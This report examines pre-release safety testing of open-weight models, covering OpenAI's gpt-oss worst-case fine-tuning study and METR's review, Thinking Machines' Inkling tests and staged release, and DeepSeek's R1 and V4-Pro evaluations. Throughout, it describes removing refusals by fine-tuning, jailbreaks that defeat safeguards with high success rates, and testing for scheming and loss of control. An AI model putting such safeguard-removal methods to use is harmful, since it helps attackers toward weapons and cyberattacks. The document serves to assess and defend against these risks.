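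In July 2025 OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which it treated as High in biology, meaning dangerous enough to need special precautions. A model about as capable as o3 was thus not far behind ChatGPT agent.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, reviewed the evidence on the model's biology results in a forum post. He put the chance that gpt-oss would in retrospect count as High at about 25%, and about 35% for o3. These are one person's guesses, but they show how much doubt a well-informed and broadly sympathetic reader could have. Greenblatt thought the release would save lives over the longer term, but he also guessed that it would cause perhaps 2,000 deaths in expectation through bioterrorism, an average that includes a small chance of a very large attack.

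o3 was also a closed model. By using it as the yardstick for gpt-oss, OpenAI carried over a judgement it could still correct to a release it could not.

### Whether other open models were near enough

Wallace and colleagues say they gave marginal risk more weight than OpenAI had for earlier releases, because a developer can do little once weights are public. This makes some sense, but it also means a developer that misjudges the risk can't undo the release, which is a reason to leave a wider margin on absolute risk.

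The comparison with other models was uneven because OpenAI did not fine-tune the Chinese models for harm or give them the same tools. Wallace and colleagues admit that this underestimated those models' worst case. On the first biology test, where the Chinese models sometimes refused, OpenAI used jailbreaks to get answers. A fairer test would probably have raised their scores and made gpt-oss look less exceptional. The marginal risk of the release was therefore probably lower than the study suggests, but the absolute risk from models already in circulation was higher.

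The gap between gpt-oss and the three rival models varied by test. On most biology tests, at least one rival scored at or near the level of gpt-oss as released and without browsing, the setup closest to the rivals' own test conditions. But both the released and fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss did significantly better than all three rivals on a test about errors in laboratory procedures. OpenAI wrote that test for the study from unpublished procedures that experts had used in their own laboratories, so the models could not have memorised the answers.

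thezvi looked at one of OpenAI's charts and thought the gain over other open models might be substantial. He also pointed out that gpt-oss is much smaller than Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters, and so is faster and cheaper to run. Wallace and colleagues list ease of use among the factors that their scores leave out. It could matter a good deal to an attacker who owns one processor. It matters less to the attacker in the study, who has millions of dollars.

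The models used for comparison also changed during the tests. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, which the fine-tuned version generally beat. The model card's conclusion that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the field depends on Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, which were released partway through the tests. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that many small advances of this kind can add up.

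OpenAI's choice of comparisons is odd. It declined to publish a comparison of gpt-oss with Chinese open models on general ability, as Goldman reported, and said it would leave that to others. But it did compare them on dangerous biology, where finding gpt-oss no better would help OpenAI's case.

### What the results contributed

Wallace and colleagues write that the results "contributed to our decision to release the model". They add that the paper does not settle how risky the release was, because OpenAI also weighs threat models, safeguards and other evidence. The claim that the results contributed is modest and probably accurate, since the tests came early enough to stop the release, a senior internal group reviewed them, and OpenAI had shown in July that it was willing to miss a launch date.

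It is unclear what test result would have stopped the release. If the fine-tuned model had reached High, that presumably would have weighed heavily against release, but OpenAI published no commitment to withhold the weights in that case, and no figure for how large an advance in biology would be too large. thezvi thought it was right to combine an absolute limit with a relative one, provided that different results really would have stopped the release.

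Even critics of the release credited OpenAI for the testing. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher quoted by thezvi, praised the company for fine-tuning the model and taking outside advice. He also said that OpenAI had once promised tests this rigorous for all its frontier models, had not kept the promise and then quietly dropped it.

thezvi's main objection to the release was that rival companies, especially in China, could learn from the model's reasoning and use it to train their own models. He thought this made the release a huge mistake, even leaving direct misuse aside. The study did not cover this risk, which fine-tuning a model for harm cannot measure.

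OpenAI has since relied on the same findings for gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that sort content according to a written policy. It fine-tuned them from gpt-oss without adding any biology or hacking data, and decided the earlier worst-case estimate still applied. That seems reasonable, since an attacker could start from the original gpt-oss anyway.

### What OpenAI shared and withheld

Wallace and colleagues accept that attackers can learn something from the description of their procedure. But they say they share only high-level details, and they think the benefits of being open about the process outweigh the danger. They did not release the altered weights.

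The argument is easy to accept for the removal of refusals, because the technique was already public in several forms. It is less clear-cut for the specialist training. The paper is more detailed than the phrase "high-level" suggests, and includes the sources of much of the training data. But it leaves out the code and most of what a team would need to repeat the work, and the attackers most able to fill those gaps are the least likely to need the paper. The finding that specialist training in hacking achieved so little may even have discouraged some people from trying it.

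OpenAI was right to withhold the altered weights. Releasing them would have given people the most capable version of the model along with the warning about it, and anyone could have run it without skill or money.

OpenAI did not publish its thresholds for High, though a cut-off score on a biology test would not help anybody make a weapon. Publishing one would have let outsiders see how close gpt-oss came to High, and made it harder for OpenAI to change the threshold for a later model.

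### What a reader could check

Since the weights are public, anyone with suitable hardware can remove the refusals from gpt-oss and test whether it stays as capable as Wallace and colleagues found. Outsiders can also compare it with other open models on public tests. Many of the hacking challenges came from public competitions, and one of the biology tests is adapted from a public set. heise's *OpenAI publishes new open models* reported that OpenAI was also publishing evaluation code, prompts and guidelines.

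The central result is much harder to repeat. OpenAI explains in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it asked outside experts to review its methods rather than redo the fine-tuning, because few organisations beyond the major AI laboratories have the infrastructure and expertise. If so, few attackers have them either, which supports the study's account of the threat. But readers then have to trust that OpenAI tried hard. Wallace and colleagues give a budget for the imagined attacker but don't say how much computing they used themselves.

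Several of the tests are closed to outsiders too. OpenAI had not published its questions on practical know-how, which keeps models from learning the answers but also keeps outsiders from checking the scores. Readers also cannot run the helpful-only version of o3 used for comparison or see what the Safety Advisory Group discussed.

OpenAI's paper on the fine-tuning and its gpt-oss model card disagree slightly. Wallace and colleagues write in the paper that no model solved a cyber range without hints, while the model card reports that every model failed even with hints. The paper puts the fine-tuned gpt-oss one point ahead of o3 on practical know-how, but the card puts o3 first. The results differ partly because the paper covers a nearly finished version of gpt-oss and the card covers the released one, so the figures are not exactly comparable. The differences are small and would not have changed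 the decision to release gpt-oss, but the margin between gpt-oss and o3 was also small.

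## How outside reviewers judged the gpt-oss study

Few outsiders could repeat OpenAI's fine-tuning of gpt-oss, so the company asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to criticise the method while there was still time to change it. METR later published its own account of the review, so readers can compare what METR asked for with what OpenAI says it did.

### METR's narrow task

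OpenAI gave the reviewers an early draft of its paper, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts of some tests. The results in the draft came from o4-mini, a closed model on which OpenAI had tested the method. The reviewers then had an hour to question the researchers. OpenAI took their recommendations into account when it ran the experiments on gpt-oss-120b. METR read those results in the published paper and did not repeat the experiments.

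OpenAI also limited what the reviewers could recommend. Each recommendation had to bear on catastrophic risk and either draw more dangerous capability out of the model or add a test. It also had to be something OpenAI could do within 14 business days, using data it could obtain. This ruled out slow experiments, such as watching novices attempt laboratory work with the model's help.

METR approved of the study's method, but its review covered only biology, chemistry and hacking. It did not assess the model's overall abilities or "evaluate the merits of releasing its weights".

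OpenAI also did not ask METR about groups with more resources than the attacker OpenAI had imagined. METR's example is a biology start-up that heavily retrains gpt-oss for its own purposes and then publishes the new weights. An attacker could download those weights and get the expensive training for free, even if the start-up meant no harm.

### Seventeen recommendations

METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. Most were about further tests or elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can.

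| Kind of recommendation | Made | Adopted, by METR's count | Urgent | Urgent and adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better elicitation | 7 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Further tests | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Other information | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 (partly addressed) |
| Protective measures | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These figures add up to eight adopted recommendations, while METR reads OpenAI as claiming nine in its model card. The ninth is probably the urgent request for clear criteria for High capability, which METR considers only partly addressed.

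By OpenAI's count, the three reviewers made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers marked as urgent. In an appendix to the model card, it explains why it turned down the other three. Those three probably came from SecureBio or Kang, since METR writes that OpenAI at least partly addressed all six of its own.

The appendix does not list the eight less urgent recommendations that OpenAI turned down, or explain why it did so. OpenAI gave METR its reasons privately, but METR does not list the recommendations either, so readers can't tell which four further tests OpenAI decided against or whether any of them might have changed the result.

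### What OpenAI changed

The most important changes concerned ProtocolQA, the test on errors in published laboratory procedures. Each of its 108 questions describes a procedure with a serious mistake and the failed result, and asks how to fix it. METR examined this test especially closely because o3 had beaten the experts on every other older biology test, so a mistake in ProtocolQA could have changed whether a model counted as High.

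METR asked OpenAI to check that the scores were sound. An earlier version of the test had overestimated how well models did, so OpenAI corrected it and reran all the models. The correction was the right thing to do, though it presumably lowered the scores and so would have helped the case for release.

OpenAI also added the test on unpublished procedures, which has three questions on each of 52 procedures. Twelve experts with doctorates took it for comparison. This is the test on which gpt-oss clearly beat all three Chinese rivals. The review therefore led OpenAI to some of the strongest evidence against its own view that the release would add little, which is a good sign that the review was more than a formality.

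METR also wanted OpenAI to train the model on tasks more like those in ProtocolQA, since a model that has never practised a skill may look less capable than it could become. OpenAI did so, but in the appendix it says the purpose was to "confirm no harmful uplift". That is an odd aim for an experiment meant to find the worst case, though the wording may just be careless.

Reviewers also made an urgent request that OpenAI separate failures caused by refusal from failures caused by lack of ability. OpenAI added results for a version of the model with only its refusals removed. Readers needed these results to see that little of the gain in biology came from the specialist training.

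Some of the other changes described as "implemented" were incomplete. METR had asked for graphs showing how scores in both biology and hacking rise when a model gets more attempts. OpenAI writes that it added them for both, but METR found them for only one test and still counted the request as met. METR had also asked what computing power, expertise and data a "low-resource" attacker would have. OpenAI described a skilled attacker with a seven-figure budget, who has few resources only compared with a large laboratory or a state. It left cost estimates for later.

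### What OpenAI turned down

One reviewer wanted OpenAI to let the model make several attempts at every test and keep the best one. OpenAI had done this in some hacking tests and expected little benefit from doing it in all tests. That is plausible, because its other efforts to raise the hacking scores had achieved little. But a worst-case study shouldn't rely on an expected result, especially in biology, where the fine-tuned model was closer to the experts' level.

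Another recommendation was to drop ProtocolQA from the criteria for High because it covers only part of the troubleshooting that a weapon-maker would need. OpenAI replied that the test measured something its other tests missed, and that wider changes to the criteria were beyond the scope of the release. OpenAI was right that ProtocolQA was useful, but the company also had an interest in keeping it, because its judgement that o3 was below High would otherwise have depended largely on the new test.

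The third proposal dealt with attackers who might put harmless-looking questions to a stronger closed model and turn to an open one only when the closed model refused. The reviewer suggested calculating a combined score to see how much an open model would add. OpenAI answered that its tests consist mostly of harmless substitute questions, which closed models already answer, so the calculation would reveal little about real malicious tasks.

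This is a fair answer, but it exposes a weakness in the study. An open model without refusals helps an attacker most with questions that closed models won't answer, and most of OpenAI's tests contain few such questions.

### The missing criteria for High

METR judged the study favourably overall. It classed five of its six urgent recommendations as implemented, and its main remaining concern was how OpenAI decides that a model has reached High.

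OpenAI writes in the model card that it "clarified the preparedness criteria". METR disagrees, because OpenAI has not published the criteria or its reasons for them. The closest the card comes to a criterion is an "indicative threshold" of 36.4% on the new test of unpublished procedures, which is the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. OpenAI does not explain how it combines the results of several tests into one decision.

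When METR first asked about the criteria, OpenAI described a "holistic process" that considers test results alongside threat models and safeguards. When METR asked again after the paper came out, OpenAI mentioned its internal thresholds, which it called "pre-registered". The two answers are compatible, because OpenAI's framework treats scores as one input to a broader judgement. But thresholds don't constrain a company much if it sets them in private and can overrule them.

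As a compromise, METR suggests that developers whose tests change often could update their thresholds regularly and show them to the public or to outside reviewers before each evaluation. Reviewers could then check that nobody had moved a threshold after seeing the results.

### The terms of the review

METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its account to OpenAI for approval. In return, it saw details of the training data that OpenAI had not made public. Some secrecy was reasonable, because material for training a model to do harm could help an attacker.

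METR writes that OpenAI's review did not change METR's conclusions, but that METR made one material edit at OpenAI's request. Its discussion of the request for clear criteria had originally mentioned differences between the early draft and the published paper. OpenAI asked METR to remove this reference because it considers the content of drafts confidential.

Readers can't judge whether the differences were trivial, and the cut was in the part of the account where METR was least satisfied. A comparison of two drafts on this point seems unlikely to have helped an attacker. But METR's criticism of the thresholds stayed in, as did a footnote explaining the edit. A reviewer with weaker terms might have had to leave out both.

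The recommendations reached OpenAI's researchers and its Safety Advisory Group before the release. METR published its account in October 2025, two to three months after the weights were released. Until then, the public had only OpenAI's summary, which listed the request for clear criteria among the recommendations OpenAI had implemented.

SecureBio tested the fine-tuned model mainly against DeepSeek R1-0528. OpenAI made the later comparisons with Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking itself, so the outside testing did not cover the two models on which OpenAI's conclusion about marginal risk depends.

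### Greenblatt's assessment

In his forum post on gpt-oss, Ryan Greenblatt wrote that he was glad OpenAI had sought outside feedback and that the choice of experts did not look cherry-picked to him. He was also fairly happy with the tests and with how OpenAI's graphs presented them.

He was less sure that OpenAI had drawn out the model's full capabilities. He thought it had done a reasonable job for a low or moderate effort, meaning one with little new research into eliciting the model's ability in biology. Wallace and colleagues describe the same work as an attempt to "elicit maximum capabilities".

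Greenblatt could not tell what the experts thought of OpenAI's conclusion. He guessed that they were mostly satisfied with the quality of the tests once OpenAI had made its changes. In his view, though, the tests did not rule out that gpt-oss had High capability or that models like it could contribute to many deaths. He wanted outside experts to give their opinion on the overall interpretation in future.

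According to its later account, METR gave no opinion on the release. Without OpenAI's thresholds, it also could not check the finding that the model was below High capability.

Greenblatt thought the tests were fairly strong evidence that gpt-oss was not much more useful for biological weapons than other open models. He considered the absolute risk more important, and thought developers should look at it if they want to avoid a race to the bottom.

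One reader replied that gpt-oss posed almost no risk because it was much weaker than its benchmark scores suggested. The reader said it did badly on unusual or private tests and made up facts too often to be useful. Greenblatt called this plausible and said he had looked only at the benchmarks. He added that competing open models were probably also tuned to do well on benchmarks, at least somewhat.

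Another reader, who had worked in a biology laboratory, doubted that any existing test could measure the risk. Many laboratory skills are manual, such as holding a pipette without contaminating a sample, and are hard to test with written questions. This seems the stronger objection, because it applies to both high and low scores. Measuring such skills requires trials with people in laboratories, which would have been difficult to fit into 14 business days.

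### Later evidence on the added risk

Wallace and colleagues expected that gpt-oss might "marginally increase biological capabilities" among open models without substantially advancing them. A documented case of misuse, or a trial measuring how much the model helps novices, would test this directly, while the progress of other open models is only indirect evidence.

By September 2026, the best open models were about four months behind the best closed ones, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). Eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, had open weights, and Chinese developers had built seven of those eight. An attacker can now start from stronger models than gpt-oss, so whatever gpt-oss added in August 2025 has probably lost most of its importance.

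Mozilla's figures fit the forecast of a small added risk but do not confirm it. They measure general ability and use, and a model can lead in biology without leading overall. They also provide little information about the first months after the release, when gpt-oss had fewer rivals. If its marginal risk has since shrunk, that is because everyone, including attackers, now has access to more capable models.

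In April 2026, people were still downloading the larger gpt-oss model about 4.3 million times a month and the smaller one about 7.4 million times, according to OpenAI's Hugging Face page. OpenAI had fine-tuned only the larger model for harm, which made sense for estimating the worst case because it is generally more capable. Microsoft later attacked the smaller model's safeguards.

### OpenAI's later open models

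Wallace and colleagues hoped their method would guide estimates of harm from future open releases. OpenAI has released several open models since, but does not appear to have published another study of this kind.

OpenAI relied on the original findings for its content-sorting models, gpt-oss-safeguard, but ran its usual refusal tests because people might use the models as chatbots against its advice. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports results mostly close to those of the original models, though scores in some categories of the harder test fell by almost nine percentage points. These tests cover only how the models behave as released.

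In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds names, addresses, passwords and other private details in text so that people can remove them. It has 1.5 billion parameters (OpenAI, 2026), compared with about 117 billion for gpt-oss-120b, and it labels text but does not generate it. The model card has no section on fine-tuning the model for harm, and such a study would have had little point. OpenAI has also put an even smaller research model, circuit-sparsity, on Hugging Face.

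None of these releases shows whether OpenAI would repeat the study for a model that might be dangerous. The company's prominent launches in autumn 2026, such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Terra, were not open-weight models. But in July 2026 it joined Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others in signing an open letter against "premature restrictions" on open models, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta*.

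## Thinking Machines removes Inkling's refusals and reports the result briefly

Thinking Machines Lab, an American company led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, released its first open-weight model, Inkling, on 15 July 2026. Inkling has 975 billion parameters and accepts text, images and sound. Inkling-Small, which performs about as well at roughly a quarter of the size, followed on 30 July. Before releasing them, the company trained versions of both models to stop refusing requests and tested those versions for dangerous abilities, much as OpenAI had done with gpt-oss. Thinking Machines reported its experiment in a few paragraphs rather than in a full paper like OpenAI's.

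Thinking Machines expects people to retrain Inkling. It sells a fine-tuning service called Tinker, and Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that the company was focusing on customisation rather than trying to beat OpenAI and Anthropic on benchmarks. Because ordinary retraining can weaken a model's refusals, many of Inkling's users could weaken them by accident.

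### Three kinds of test

The fullest account of the testing is Thinking Machines' blog post of 31 July, *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. The company first ran its own evaluations. It tested what the models knew about hacking and about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and whether they could use that knowledge in realistic settings. It also sent them openly harmful requests, and a mix of harmful prompts and harmless look-alikes in 17 languages. In each case, the company found the results in line with those of other open models.

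Four outside organisations then tested Inkling before its release. Scale AI looked for ways to make the model break Thinking Machines' rules, and Handshake AI tested how it treated vulnerable users, such as people at risk of suicide. Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. FAR.AI, which had earlier measured the safety gap in Llama 3, tried to draw out dangerous abilities in hacking and CBRN.

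Thinking Machines sums up all four reviews in one sentence, reporting that the testers found no abilities that would meaningfully add to the risk from existing open models or, "where relevant", no safeguards meaningfully weaker than those of such models. It is unclear which testers reached which finding. This matters most for FAR.AI's work, because a finding about refusals would reveal little about the model's abilities.

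For the last test, the company fine-tuned helpful-only versions of both models and ran them on its CBRN and hacking evaluations. It reports that they gave no new uplift (extra help for an attacker) and remained comparable to existing open models.

Thinking Machines ran this test because, in its words, "refusal behavior cannot be treated as a durable safeguard" for open weights. FAR.AI's "evil twin" advice is based on the same reasoning. By that reasoning, the helpful-only result is the most important one for judging deliberate misuse, but Thinking Machines published very little about it.

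### What the company left out

Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) mentions the helpful-only versions in part of one sentence, and the company's *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) repeats the wording almost exactly. Neither the cards nor the blog post gives a score for any dangerous ability, the amount of data and computing power the company used to remove the refusals, or the names of the open models behind the claim of no added risk.

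The cards do give scores for refusals. On FORTRESS, a test that includes adversarial requests, Inkling scored 78.0%, narrowly ahead of the best of the five other open models in the table and far ahead of DeepSeek V4-Pro, which scored 36.0%. The cards give no scores for the abilities that the refusals restrict, even though the company does not expect the refusals to last.

Without those figures, the main result is hard to interpret. Thinking Machines writes that removing the refusals did not reveal "substantially greater capability". Inkling may have had little dangerous capability for the refusals to mask. Or the tests may have consisted largely of harmless substitute questions, which the ordinary version would already have answered, as the Llama 3 models did in FAR.AI's tests. Scores for both versions and the ordinary version's refusal rate would help show which explanation is right.

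Thinking Machines calls the experiment a study of "worst-case capabilities", but it describes only training the models to comply. It mentions no training meant to add abilities, like the second kind OpenAI used. Such training added little to gpt-oss but a great deal to GLM-5.3. Because Thinking Machines sells fine-tuning, it has particular reason to find out how much ability its customers could add.

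The conclusion is plausible, at least for hacking. GLM-5.2, the strongest open model at hacking that June, scored 82.7% on a test of command-line work, while Inkling scored 63.8%. A model that far behind in general computer skills is unlikely to be better at hacking. The card has no similar comparison for biology.

In *Inkling* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison found the model card much shorter than he had come to expect from American laboratories. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) argues that publishing results lets outsiders examine the methods behind them. Thinking Machines does not explain the omissions, which may be due to a lack of time or staff rather than secrecy.

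No fuller account of the Inkling tests appears to have come out since. In early August 2026, Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page listed its assessments of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, but not Inkling. FAR.AI does not seem to have published a report on its part. Later that month, Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offered researchers up to $50,000 in Tinker credits to study questions including how to estimate a model's marginal risk and how quickly safeguards weaken as an attacker puts in more time, data or effort. The company did not report either quantity for Inkling, and it evidently regards measuring them as unfinished work.

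### Opening a model in stages

Thinking Machines does not think that testing a model is enough, because the danger also depends on how well other people can defend themselves. It proposes to widen access step by step, as the evidence allows:

- Selected defenders use the model on the company's servers, so that they can find and fix weaknesses in their own systems.
- Vetted defenders fine-tune it there to build protective tools, and vetted safety researchers study its internal workings.
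- The public uses it under monitoring, which lets the company see what kinds of misuse appear.
- The company releases the weights.

Until the last stage, the company keeps the weights and can cut off anyone who misuses the model, though hosted fine-tuning is riskier than ordinary use. A model may stay at one stage indefinitely, or move to the next later because defences have improved.

Thinking Machines compares early access for defenders to the private warning a software maker gets before a researcher publishes a flaw. Both allow time for repairs, but the defenders repair their own systems, which doesn't change the model's dangerous abilities.

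The company admits that it has not settled what evidence should justify moving to the next stage, or how uncertainty should affect that decision. It also leaves open what should pause a release and how to measure whether defenders are ready. It promised a more detailed framework with "stop conditions" but does not appear to have published it yet. Until it does, the proposal describes a sensible order of steps but does not oblige the company to withhold anything.

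Thinking Machines skipped most of these steps with Inkling, because it released the weights the same day the model became available on Tinker. It held back Inkling-Small's weights for about two weeks while it finished testing. It followed the proposal more closely with its next model. According to the company's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026), it opened the model to customers on Tinker on 5 November, including for fine-tuning, and intended to release the weights the following week, once outside safety testing was complete.

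That order is better than releasing the weights first, because the company could still have reacted to a bad result. But a week gives defenders little time to learn from a model or repair anything. The company also named the release week before the tests were finished, which suggests that it did not expect the results to change its plans.

### How the comparison moved

OpenAI and Thinking Machines both justified their releases partly by pointing to the open models already available. The set of available models changed completely in the eleven months between gpt-oss and Inkling.

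| Release | Open models used for comparison | What the published comparison covers |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, August 2025 | DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2, Qwen 3 Thinking | Dangerous biology |
| Inkling, July 2026 | Nemotron 3 Ultra, Kimi K2.5, Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | General ability and refusals |
| Inkling-Small, July 2026 | Qwen3.5, MiMo V2.5, MiniMax M2.7, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Nemotron 3 Ultra, Inkling | General ability and refusals |
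| Inkling 2 Small, November 2026 | GLM-5.3-Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Muse Spark Open, Kimi K3 | Coding and AI research tasks |

The rows for the Inkling models are only a guide, because Thinking Machines has not said which models it compared Inkling and Inkling-Small with when it judged their danger. If GLM-5.2 was among them, the standard was loose, since that model would help build cyberattacks even with its safeguards in place. By the end of July, Inkling was one of the existing open models the company compared Inkling-Small with.

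Suppose, using invented numbers, that a test scores models from 0 to 100 for danger, and that experts agree no model above 60 should be public. The highest-scoring open model is at 51. Five developers then release one model each, and each scores 2 points above the previous highest, so the fifth scores 61.

| Release (invented) | Best open model before | New model | Increase | Above 60? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
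| 1 | 51 | 53 | 2 | No |
| 2 | 53 | 55 | 2 | No |
| 3 | 55 | 57 | 2 | No |
| 4 | 57 | 59 | 2 | No |
| 5 | 59 | 61 | 2 | Yes |

After *n* releases, the best open model scores 51 + 2*n*, so it passes 60 at the fifth release. Each developer can truthfully report that its model adds little. If the test has a margin of error of 3 points, each can also report no clear difference from the best existing model, although the best score has risen by 10 points over the five releases.

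Real models improve less evenly. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026) gave the new model 31 points on its index of general ability, 18 more than Inkling-Small. The company made that gain in about three months, though the index does not measure danger. Artificial Analysis still expected Inkling 2 Small to be the highest-scoring open model only among those from outside China. A developer can therefore improve its own model greatly and still truthfully say that it is behind the best open model.

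### Whether to add a fixed limit

The argument for judging a release by its marginal risk is that withholding a model protects almost nobody if people can already download an equally dangerous one for free, and the public loses whatever benefits the new model would have brought. Thinking Machines argues that open weights let outsiders inspect and change the assumptions built into a model, and keep expertise from concentrating in a few laboratories. It also points out that researchers studying open weights discovered how shallow refusals are.

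Other developers reason similarly. DeepSeek also uses reference models. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on a model for writing and analysing code, concludes that the model poses no frontier risks beyond those in "the current AI ecosystem". Meta gives this as its reason for releasing the weights.

This reasoning is weak because it uses existing models as its baseline, when perhaps nobody ever judged them safe. One careless release also lowers the standard for every developer that follows. A fixed limit on absolute risk stays the same regardless of what others release. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory uses such limits in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), which sets "red lines" for intolerable risk and "yellow lines" as early warnings. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* recommends stricter conditions for releasing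 more capable models and suggests restricting access to some future weights.

A fixed limit has problems too. Existing tests are too crude to show exactly where to set it, and it restrains only developers who accept it. In the invented example, a sixth developer with a model at 63 could fairly object that withholding it would achieve little, because anyone can already download the model at 61.

The objection is much weaker for the fifth developer. If an untrained person could carry out an attack with the help of a model that scores roughly 60, the step from 59 to 61 is far more dangerous than the step from 51 to 53. Estimates of marginal risk would reflect this difference if developers measured expected harm, but they usually compare test scores. A fixed limit is therefore most useful just before any open model has crossed it, when a single developer's restraint still makes a difference.

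Thinking Machines says that not advancing the frontier of dangerous abilities is "important but not sufficient" for release, and that it also considered whether Inkling would make existing dangerous abilities easier to use. Inkling-Small, for example, can run in compressed form on a single high-end processor, although DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open model of almost the same size, was already available. These are still comparisons with other models, and the company has not named a level of danger at which it would keep a model's weights closed regardless of what its rivals had released.

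## DeepSeek reports R1's weaknesses, then sets conditions for releasing weights

In January 2025, the Hangzhou company DeepSeek released the weights of R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. The company did not publish a safety evaluation of R1 until that September, in a paper in *Nature*. By December 2026, it had paid an outside group to test a newer model and published a policy on when it would withhold weights. The policy requires DeepSeek to test a model before releasing it, but this test seems less demanding than the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss.

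### What DeepSeek reported about R1

In the *Nature* paper, DeepSeek describes testing R1 on public sets of harmful questions and on 1,120 questions of its own. It also tested the model in many languages and with jailbreaks. It compared R1 with and without the service-level filter, which flags conversations containing suspicious keywords and sends them to another DeepSeek model for review. DeepSeek judged R1's safety to be moderate without the filter, about level with a May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and judged the model considerably safer with it.

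Jailbreaks made every model in the comparison give more unsafe answers. DeepSeek acknowledged that a jailbroken R1 could produce plans for making explosives, and that better reasoning could make such plans more practical. It thought open models were especially vulnerable because they run without DeepSeek's filter. It advised developers who build services on them to add similar controls.

This is sensible advice for a company that runs a chatbot, but it does nothing against deliberate misuse. DeepSeek conceded in the same paper that people could damage a public model's built-in safeguards by fine-tuning it, but did not report trying this.

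DeepSeek added the safety section after *Nature*'s reviewers pointed out that the draft had too little on safety. People had been downloading R1 for months by then, so the evaluation came too late to affect the release.

DeepSeek may have known more than it published. In *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*, Chang and Hsiao cite a newspaper report, based on unnamed sources, that the company had quietly assessed how its models might affect public safety and social stability. The results and scope remained secret. Chang and Hsiao link this secrecy to Beijing's caution, which they say leads Chinese companies to keep information about AI risks confidential. If they are right, these companies may withhold results for political reasons as well as the usual ones of safety and convenience.

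### FAR.AI's test of R1

FAR.AI had already tested DeepSeek's models in February 2025, about two weeks after R1 came out. In *Illusory Safety*, Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2025) combined fine-tuning with jailbreaks, an approach that FAR.AI described more fully that July. They fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had made by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers, rather than R1 itself, which has 671 billion parameters. They also fine-tuned closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

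Before the attack, the four models refused almost every harmful request. An AI judge scored how specifically and convincingly each model's answers helped with the requests, and no model scored above 6%. After the attack, all four scored above 80% and rarely refused.

A higher score did not always mean a more dangerous model. One altered version of the DeepSeek model scored 93% and refused only 1.7% of requests, but it had stopped reasoning and its answers were much worse. Murphy and colleagues therefore read the answers from the version they reported and found them typically detailed. They tried more than 30 versions of the attack. Even the request that the models refused most often got an answer seven times, so the models did not reliably refuse any kind of request in the test.

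The researchers tested the full R1 only with jailbreaks, about a dozen of them. It resisted somewhat less well than the other models, especially when the request concerned fraud, vandalism or cybercrime. This matches what DeepSeek later reported. The fine-tuning result concerns the danger that DeepSeek mentioned but did not test. It comes from a smaller model built on Llama, so it is only indirect evidence about R1. But Llama 2 and gpt-oss lost their refusals just as easily, so R1 very likely would too.

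DeepSeek could still have made its next models harder to attack. In May 2026 FAR.AI tested the built-in safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. *Security Stress Test* (2026) reports that attackers with little skill got past these safeguards 98% to 100% of the time in every area, including weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. A publicly available jailbreak written for the model's predecessor still worked unchanged, so publicity alone had evidently not led DeepSeek to fix the weakness.

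### DeepSeek pays for an outside evaluation

DeepSeek released a new version of V4-Pro on 13 August 2026 and commissioned Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, to evaluate it. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) came out in late November, more than three months after the model, so it was also too late to affect the release.

The terms gave Concordia a good deal of independence. It designed, ran and interpreted the tests, and the two sides fixed the fee in advance. DeepSeek agreed not to review, change or block the findings, according to *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026). METR, by contrast, had needed OpenAI's approval for its account of the gpt-oss study. But Concordia tested the model only by sending it requests and reading the answers.

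Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) counts 36 evaluations in the 84-page report, of which 16 tested what the model could do, 13 tested how it tended to behave and 7 tested how well it resisted attacks. They covered hacking, biology, chemistry, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Concordia compared the model with its April version, the open models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, and OpenAI's closed GPT-5.6 Sol.

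Concordia AI found that V4-Pro's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best open and closed models in all five areas. The model could help somebody find and exploit software flaws, but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It beat the human baseline on some biology tests and could help with tasks such as working out why a laboratory experiment had failed. Le Monde Informatique notes that these results do not establish that the model could help with every stage of making a biological weapon.

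The August version was much safer than the April one, but it broke safety rules much more often without the filters. The filters improved its resistance to attack by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology, and with them on it was at least as safe as the comparable open models in the study. Jailbreaks that adapted to the model's answers lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100.

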